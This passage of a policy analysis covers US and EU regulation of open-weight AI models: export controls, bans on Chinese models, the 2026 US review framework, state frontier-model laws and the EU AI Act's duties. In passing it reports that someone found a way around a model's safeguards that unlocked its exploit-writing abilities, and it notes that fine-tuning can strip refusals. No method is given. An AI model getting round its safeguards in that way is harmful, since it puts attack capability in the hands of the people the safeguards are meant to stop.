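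The Commerce Department wrote the exemption and could try to narrow it, but the tighter rules would bind only people under American jurisdiction. Just Security argued that controls on open models would be easy to get around and would reduce American influence. Meta had compared such controls with the encryption rules of the 1990s, and critics quoted in CEPA's *Curbing Code* found little evidence that those rules had achieved their stated goals.

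To keep Chinese models out, the government would need a law on imports or use, and it has one that might work. Emergency powers let the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in technology from foreign adversaries, and in 2024 the department used them to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans. Kaspersky was an easier target because it relied on continuing licence sales and updates, which the ban could cut off, while model weights need neither. The statute behind these powers also exempts "information or informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked an order against TikTok. No court has decided whether the exemption covers model weights.

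The First Amendment, which protects speech from the government, raises a similar question. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that computer source code is protected because programmers use it to communicate ideas. The case for protecting weights is weaker because nobody can read them, but researchers publish them to share results, and the models' output is mostly text. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but advises including First Amendment protections in any licensing system. In older cases about film censorship, the Supreme Court required quick decisions, prompt review by a judge, and that the censor bear the burden of proof. An agency that tested a model for months before allowing its release would find these requirements hard to meet.

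A ban on foreign weights would still raise a First Amendment problem, because Americans have some right to read what a foreign company like Moonshot publishes, even if the company itself has no First Amendment rights in Beijing. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad. A more recent decision helps the government: in January 2025 the Court upheld the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it shut out of the country. The Court did so mainly because the app collected so much data about Americans. That reasoning would support a ban on DeepSeek's app much better than a ban on weights that Airbnb runs in an American data centre. A rule on what agencies buy for themselves would be the easiest to defend in court.

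### What remains within reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks "at the right chokepoints". Chips are the obvious chokepoint because they are physical and Chinese developers need them for the next model. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centres abroad. Such a rule may delay Moonshot's next model, but it would not affect the copies of Kimi already in use.

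A government that wants to restrict Chinese models would do best to target the companies that distribute them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, suggests that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act. The US government could order Hugging Face, an American company, to take down a Chinese model's page, but this would mostly inconvenience honest users, since Chinese sites would still offer the file. Ordering American cloud companies to drop a model would have more effect, at least when the model is as large as Kimi K3 and few customers can run it themselves.

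Regulators could also require less of a host than dropping the model. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models, including foreign ones, "a terrible idea", but would still require their developers to reduce foreseeable risks, because harm can come from ordinary use as well as deliberate misuse. American regulators have little power over a developer in Beijing, so in practice much of that duty would fall on the American host.

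### Attackers and dependent companies

Amodei objected to banning businesses from using Chinese models because the people he worries about are not law-abiding businesses. Breaches in South Korea support his objection. Several large banks and other financial institutions there suffered breaches within days of each other in the autumn of 2026, and the House chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korea had already acted against DeepSeek's app and kept it off some government computers. Those measures could not have stopped someone who had the model's weights, nor could a ban on corporate use.

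Supporters of restrictions can accept all of this, because their case is mostly about dependence, and the law-abiding companies that a rule would bind are the ones whose dependence worries them. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost", so they won't limit their reliance on Chinese models unless someone makes them. This is a fair reply to Amodei, but it means nobody should defend such a rule as protection against hackers. The chairmen come close to doing so when they use the Korean attack and Airbnb's chatbot in the same argument.

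A restriction also leaves open what the companies would use instead. The committees concede that the United States lacks an open-weight model that competes on price and performance, and Brookings warns that a ban would weaken the incentive to build one and invite retaliation. It cites electric cars, where steep American tariffs on Chinese cars have led to higher prices. A company that lost access to Qwen would probably move to a closed American model and pay more, or settle for a weaker open one.

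So the order of the measures matters. The committees' first recommendations are to build an American alternative by giving developers public computing power and making federal agencies reliable customers. A ban limited to federal systems and contracts would help create that demand, since agencies and their contractors would need to replace their Chinese models. A ban on all business use would impose costs on companies like Airbnb right away, and the American models might not be ready in time.

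## The United States: testing for closed models, none for open ones

By early December 2026 the United States had adopted hardly any of these restrictions on Chinese models, apart from the order that keeps DeepSeek off federal civilian agencies' systems. Most federal action on advanced AI concerns closed models from American companies. Presidents Biden and Trump disagreed about much of AI policy, but neither restricted the publication of weights.

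### From the Diffusion Rule to the AI Action Plan

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before leaving office, and it took effect on 13 January, according to the Federal Register (2025). Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also required a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Officials would normally have refused a licence for countries outside a group of close allies, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) adds that the rule also covered certain closed models trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

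Published weights needed no licence, and ArentFox Schiff notes that most models derived from them were exempt too. A company would therefore have needed permission to send its weights privately to one customer in Brazil, but not to publish them online for everyone. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to protect American secrets, since a published model isn't secret, but much less sense if the aim is to keep a dangerous model away from certain people. In January 2025 the exemption made little difference, because Meta's largest open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, had taken only about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

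The control on weights never had much practical effect. The Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS) gave companies 120 days to comply, according to its page *Advanced compute resources*. In May 2025, days before that period ended, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. A year later, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described this as a policy of non-enforcement, which is weaker than repeal.

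In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. It gives much the same reasons as the industry's open letter a year later, including independence for start-ups, control over sensitive data and rigorous research. The plan also says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become standards in business and research worldwide. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that Trump signed an order alongside the plan to promote exports of American AI technology. Open models would serve the same aim.

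Under the plan, developers decide whether to publish weights. The government is to help, mainly by making computing power easier for start-ups and academics to get and by having NTIA encourage small businesses to adopt open models. The plan also tells CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, but it doesn't make release depend on the result.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The administration became more interested in testing as models got better at hacking. Before the June order, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release, and it renegotiated older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Trump was due to sign a broader executive order on 21 May but put it off. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other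 technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

He signed the narrower version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Some reports give the date as 3 June, but the White House's signed text is dated 2 June.

The order applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how strong a model's cyber capabilities must be to qualify, based on a classified set of tests. Unlike a compute threshold, this approach can cover a small model that is good at hacking. But the tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed out that developers also have little means of challenging a designation, because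 the record is classified and the government shares its assessments only "as appropriate".

The order does not contain the words "open weights." Under its terms, a model that crossed the NSA's threshold could be a covered frontier model whether or not its developer planned to publish its weights. Officials added the exemption for open models two months later, in the framework they wrote to carry out the order.

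Under the order, developers who choose to take part can ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public may wait considerably longer. None of these steps requires a closed model. A developer who planned to publish weights could follow them by holding the weights back for a few weeks, which would resemble the staged release that Thinking Machines recommends.

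The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of a model. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the accompanying White House fact sheet, contrasts this with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". The order instead tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which is close to what supporters of open weights ask for.

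### When access to a closed model became an export

Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration imposed a mandatory licensing requirement under a different law. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei that Anthropic must apply for a licence before exporting its Mythos or Fable models to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduces the wording. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States and led the company to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

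Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown cites public reports that an American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards that gave users the models' full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. But the regulation Lutnick relied on concerns military intelligence in particular countries, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner.

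The letter was also novel in treating remote use of a model as an export. Anthropic had not sent its weights to anyone. Foreign customers sent requests to Anthropic's servers and received the answers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export control bureau had said that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code behind it. A bill now before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power.

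If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 in May, the export regulations would generally not have applied to them, and the customers who lost access in June could have kept a copy of the model. So the department required a licence for the form of access that reveals least about a model and can be withdrawn at any time, even though publishing the weights, which reveals the most and is permanent, would not have required one. The department could perhaps send a similar letter to a developer who was about to upload dangerous weights, since they are unpublished until the upload. It has never done so, and a court would have to consider the First Amendment objections to restricting publication.

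Representative Sam Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), addressed to Lutnick and published by Liccardo's office on 18 June, called the directive a significant new use of export controls with consequences for the wider industry. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols for future releases (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He later withdrew the controls on both models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), so the courts may never decide whether he had the power to impose them. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export control bureau, told a House committee that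 other agencies had not reviewed the directive beforehand and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The directive probably put more pressure on developers of closed models to take part in the voluntary framework, because they had now seen the government shut down a rival's product without warning. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that industry executives thought it would be risky to skip the review, especially if safety concerns emerged afterwards. Developers of open models have less to fear, because the government can't suspend access to weights that have already been published.

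### The August framework

The framework that officials went over with companies on 4 August is secret, so outsiders know its content only from people the White House briefed.

According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Several sources told Axios that the framework doesn't clearly define the last two criteria. Ramkumar's sources said capability means performance on tests of cybersecurity and hacking. They expected the review to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and thought Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to take part.

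A company that submits a model gives the government up to 30 days to review it. During that time the company has to limit which of its employees can use the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed access logs. Officials from several agencies conduct the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they will release. This is sensible because later training can change what a model does.

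None of this applies to open models. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released.

It is unclear how the exemption works, because the review takes place before release, when the weights of every model are still private. Officials can tell an open model from a closed one only by asking what the developer intends to do. Developers can change their minds, as Meta did with Muse Spark, or sell access for a few days before they publish the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. An American company that followed Moonshot's example might claim the exemption from the start, or it might have to undergo a review because the model was closed on its first day.

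Reports differed on how firm the exemption was. Axios, Ramkumar, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, described it without qualification. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, wrote that officials had told the companies an extension of the framework to open-weight models was under consideration. These accounts are compatible, since officials could have exempted open models for now without promising to do so permanently.

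No public sign of an extension had appeared by early December. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported on 9 September that more than 25 organisations from left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. Those developers cannot read the document that exempts them. Officials could also narrow the exemption without telling the public, though the affected companies would have good reason to disclose the change.

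The review has affected allied governments. In September, Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1. But British testers can download a new open-weight model, Chinese or American, on the day it comes out.

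Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a broader accord, also voluntary, at the end of September. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent evaluator and put a board committee in charge. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models and set no separate terms for open weights. Since Meta and Nvidia publish weights, the accord could bring outside evaluation to some open models that the August framework leaves out.

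### Reasons for the exemption, and objections to it

The White House hasn't published its reasons for exempting open models, but its other statements and the press reports suggest several.

Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models are less capable than the best closed ones. Dangerous capabilities have therefore tended to appear first in closed models, and reviewing those models shows the government roughly what anyone will be able to download a few months later. This is a good reason to test closed models first, but a poor reason to exempt open ones, because the NSA's threshold already excludes weaker models of every kind. The exemption affects only open models capable enough to cross the threshold, and they are too capable to be exempted for being weak.

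The administration also wants American developers to move quickly. In the June fact sheet it promised to lead "without burdening innovators with unnecessary regulation", and the Action Plan treats open models as a way to spread American technology. A month's wait would set back an open-weight developer competing with Chinese companies that don't wait. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seems to worry more about a few closed developers dominating AI than about Chinese rivals (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*). If he is right, the exemption is partly competition policy. That would be hard to reconcile with the fact sheet's statement that the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers", since the framework burdens closed models but not open ones.

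A voluntary scheme also can't do much about foreign models. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, has little reason to submit a model to the American government to win goodwill in Washington. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the scheme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", and that officials are negotiating restrictions on Chinese models separately.

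Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, objects that the framework could help Chinese open-source companies. It could, mostly by delaying closed American models. Extending the review to American open models would delay those too, which would help Chinese developers more.

The stronger objection is that publishing a model's weights can't be undone. If an American company is about to publish the most capable open model in the world, 30 days of testing might reveal a danger while the company can still keep the weights private. This holds even though Chinese developers wouldn't take part, because in this case their open models would be less capable. Neither the order nor the framework, as far as is known, would let the government stop the release, but a company would find it hard to ignore such a warning.

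### State laws without an exemption

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models that select which developers to regulate by size. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

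New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it close to California's law, though developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds the yearly independent testing that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Like the Massachusetts texts, it defines deployment to include publication. It also requires developers to explain how they secure "unreleased" weights, so the drafters evidently expected some developers to release theirs. The RAISE Act does not exempt open weights either, and SB 315 likewise singles out the largest developers.

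In practice the compute threshold leaves out most open models. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters at a time, so the formula for training compute gives the number of tokens it would need to reach the threshold:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 42 × 10⁹) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens

That is 400 trillion tokens, about 32 times what Motif Technologies used for Motif 3. Later training counts too, but Meta would have needed an enormous amount of it to be covered, so Muse Spark Open is probably outside these laws, even though one of the richest companies in the world made it. Efficient designs that use only a small part of the model at a time have made such cases more common.

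If an open model did cross the threshold, its developer would have to assess it and publish the findings. In California and New York, the developer could release the weights whatever the findings were, because those states' laws are about disclosure. The duty to report incidents would also achieve less than it does for a closed model, since the developer may never learn how people use an open one.

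### The FRONTIER Act and the fight over state law

The Trump administration has opposed state laws of this kind. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws he considered onerous. In February 2026 his staff wrote to a Utah Senate leader that they were "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

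An executive order can't cancel a state law, but Congress can. On 23 July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with six sponsors, three from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. These developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent organisations review their work, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

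Unlike the state laws, the bill would let the federal government restrict a model in an emergency. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, July 2026) describes orders that a cabinet secretary could issue against a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could request a quick hearing where the secretary would have to justify the order, and violations could cost up to $10 million a day. Under the bill, no other federal power could be used for that purpose. That limit might prevent another directive like the one of 12 June, although Lutnick could reply that he acted against foreign military intelligence, not a catastrophic risk. An emergency order would be nearly useless against an open-weight model unless it was issued before the weights were published.

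Under the sponsors' original bargain, federal duties would replace state ones. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In June, more than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, had already objected to an earlier draft's three-year freeze on state laws, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

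Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and on 19 November Trahan released an outline of a different bargain. Under "floor preemption", federal law would set a minimum, and states could keep stricter rules (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

| State rule | Under the July bill | Under the November outline |
| --- | --- | --- |
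| Public safety plans and incident reports, as in SB 53 | Federal duties replace it | Survives where it protects people more than the federal duties do |
| An independent evaluation every 120 days, as the Massachusetts Senate proposed | Barred | Probably survives, if the state enacts it |
| Rules that protect minors, or that apply to businesses using AI | Survives | Probably survives |

Under the outline, somebody would still have to decide which of two rules is more protective, and that could be difficult for open-weight models. If a state required tests that only a closed model can pass, the law's supporters would call it stricter, while open-weight developers would call it a ban that leaves the public dependent on a few suppliers.

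Companies that operate nationwide would lose much of what they hoped to gain from a federal law. At an event on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argued for a single national approach, saying that differing state rules cost smaller businesses most. Fiefia said at the same event that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

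*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not accepted the changes by 1 December and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors, but she has not released the full text. The July bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to introduce a new one. OpenAI was reportedly lobbying in September for national rules that would exempt open-weight models. Even if Congress included that exemption in the new bill, the state laws could still apply to open models under floor preemption.

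## The European Union: an exemption that ends at systemic risk

The European Union already has a single law of the kind Congress is still negotiating. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models in all 27 member states. Developers of free and open-source models have fewer duties unless a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, in which case they have the same duties as other developers. Washington's August framework, by contrast, exempts open models however capable they are.

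### The duties and the exemption

A company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name is the model's "provider", even if it gives the model away. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended to July 2026, every provider of a general-purpose model has four duties. It must keep technical documentation for regulators, tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

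Article 53(2) lifts the first two duties if the model has a free and open-source licence and the provider publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Article 54(6), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lifts the duty to appoint a representative. Providers still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that these duties remain because an open release reveals a good deal about the model but not necessarily much about the training data. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

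| Duty | Closed model, or restrictive licence | Free and open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
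| Risk assessment and reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

### Where systemic risk begins

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about four times the threshold. Muse Spark Open would reach the threshold with about 40 trillion training tokens, which is plausible for a company of Meta's size, so the EU's heavier duties may well apply to it, though California's probably don't.

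Under the guidelines, providers must count the computing used for the main training run, for later training, and for generating private synthetic data, including data they discarded. But a provider that distils a small model from a large one doesn't count the computing that trained the large one. A distilled model can therefore be very capable and still stay below the threshold.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and it may learn this before training starts. It can then argue that the model isn't among the most advanced of its time. That standard rises as models improve, so a provider whose model crosses the threshold in 2027 might have a good case. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe. The duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's case. The Commission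 can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

### Three licences, and what counts as charging money

A licence qualifies for the exemption only if anyone may obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying.

| Licence | Term that decides the matter | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apache 2.0, as for Muse Glimmer | Anyone may use, change, sell and pass on the model if they keep the required notices | Qualifies |
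| Llama-type, with a user limit | A company with more than 700 million monthly users needs separate permission from Meta | Fails |
| Research-only, as for the downloadable Mistral Large 2 | Commercial use needs a separate licence | Fails |

The Llama-type licence fails the test even though its limit affects only a handful of companies, because the guidelines disqualify licences with user thresholds. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open fail for a similar reason, because their licences require large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement. A provider that fails the test can still legally release its model, but it has to write the documentation and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative.

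A qualifying licence may require users to share their modified versions on the same terms. It may instead let them sell those versions as closed products, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes. The European Commission also accepts proportionate safety restrictions and lets providers verify who downloads a model. But users must be free to redistribute what they download, so verification can't keep the weights within a trusted group.

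Charging money can also end the exemption. A provider may sell optional support or a premium version alongside a free model, but it loses the exemption if it charges businesses for use above a certain scale, makes users buy maintenance, or offers the model only on its own site with paid access or advertisements. The Commission treats a demand for personal data much like a price, unless the provider uses the data solely for security.

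### When a user becomes a provider

Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Motif 3, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, some 400,000 times less.

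Ordinary users therefore don't take on a provider's obligations, and neither does someone who removes a model's refusals with little compute, unless the Commission departs from its rough test. The Commission reasons that the original developer can't foresee the effects of very large modifications, which suggests that it expects the developer to foresee the effects of small ones, including the removal of safeguards.

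If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate the training compute of a model without systemic risk, the test's limit becomes a third of 10²³ FLOP. For a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, that limit is about one-ninetieth of the normal one. An open-weight developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore expose users who modify its model to duties they wouldn't otherwise have.

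### Whose advice entered the text

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on "foundation models" that would have applied regardless of licence. Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons, EleutherAI and two other organisations replied in July with a joint paper. They asked that developers not fall under the Act merely for sharing open-source components in a public repository, that the duties be proportionate and take account of open development, and that researchers be allowed to do limited testing in real-world conditions.

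The first two requests largely succeeded. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the final Act states that offering components through open repositories doesn't in itself count as making money from them, and Article 53(2) gives open models the separate treatment that Parliament had refused them. The third request failed, because the Act's exclusion for research expressly leaves out real-world testing. The changes from Parliament's earlier text can't be credited to the six organisations alone, because Mistral and several governments were also pressing for lighter duties.

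Mistral, a Paris company that publishes many of its models, wanted the Act to regulate products built on models, not the models themselves, as its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said publicly in November 2023. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, also campaigned for lighter rules. Also that November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties.

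The compromise of December 2023 kept binding duties, so Mistral lost on its main point. But the heavier duties applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which at the time probably included GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini, but none of Mistral's models. In February 2024, before Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and released its best model only as a closed service. Some members of Parliament felt misled, because the case for leniency had relied partly on Mistral's role as a European champion of open models.

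Meta had less visible success. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, was among more than 150 signatories of a June 2023 letter warning that Parliament's text would damage European competitiveness. In September 2024 Meta organised a letter warning that Europe might miss out on open models. It mainly asked for clearer permission to train on Europeans' data, an issue the AI Act doesn't govern.

One later change is easier to trace because the Commission published a draft of its guidelines in April 2025. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the draft with the final text and finds that the Commission changed its position on several points. It raised the threshold at which a model counts as general-purpose from about 10²² FLOP to 10²³, explaining that the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic groups and research non-profits. The higher threshold relieved many small open-source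 developers of all the duties, though the Commission didn't name anyone who had asked for the change.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states its duties in general terms, so the Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of a Code of Practice that developers can sign to show how they comply. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the process in September 2024. Independent experts led the working groups and produced three drafts before the final version of 10 July 2025. Developers of general-purpose models had separate workshops with these experts, which civil-society groups criticised as privileged access. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

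A signatory to the Code must decide before release whether the model's risks are acceptable, given how it plans to distribute the model. This favours closed models. Safeguards must withstand attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning, which is a demanding standard for open-weight developers because current safeguards often fail it. The Code lists staged access as a possible precaution, including keeping the weights private at first.

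After release, an open-weight developer can't read its users' requests. The Code suggests other sources of information, such as user reports, public forums and software repositories. These will reveal a popular tool built on the model but probably not a criminal who runs the model privately. The developer must still report any serious incident it learns about, within two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

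The Code is more lenient on security. A signatory has to protect a model's weights from theft only until it publishes them. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model weaker than one anyone can already download, and this exemption is a form of marginal-risk reasoning.

Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code. Meta refused, PPC Land reported in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He didn't say which measures he meant or single out open weights, though the safety chapter was an obvious problem for a company that had published models as large as Llama 3.1 405B.

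Mistral also had reservations. Days before it signed, Mensch had joined other European executives in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the Act. But both companies had to follow the law whether or not they signed. A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means, and under the guidelines it may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Mistral sells to European governments and companies and can't easily leave the market, so it had more to gain from a good relationship with the regulator.

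### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only a year later. Models on the market before August 2025, including the original R1 and Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)). The Commission gave the AI Office 38 more staff, and KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* named DeepSeek among the companies they would monitor.

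The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. One set concerned safety, security and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed training summaries nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. The second set matters for developers of open models because the exemption doesn't remove the duty to publish a summary.

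The Commission at first withheld the recipients' names and countries, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). In October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, which she didn't name, had received requests (dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents. It also reported an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the rules fully, including with fines and removal from the market. No public report by early December described a fine or a withdrawal under these rules.

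### How the rules reach a Chinese model

The Act applies to Moonshot even if it has no office in Europe. The guidelines count the first upload of a model to a public repository for download in the EU as placing it on the market, and Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face (The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*). Hugging Face only hosts the model, so the provider is Moonshot. Because Kimi K3's licence fails the test, Moonshot must provide the documentation and have a European representative whether or not the model has systemic risk.

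The model would face the heavier duties if it were classified as posing systemic risk. When Moonshot unveiled it, the company claimed performance approaching that of Anthropic's Fable, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). That claim would help the Commission justify a designation even if the model's compute were below the threshold. Moonshot could respond by citing a British test that, The Decoder reports, found the model's cyber abilities far behind the frontier.

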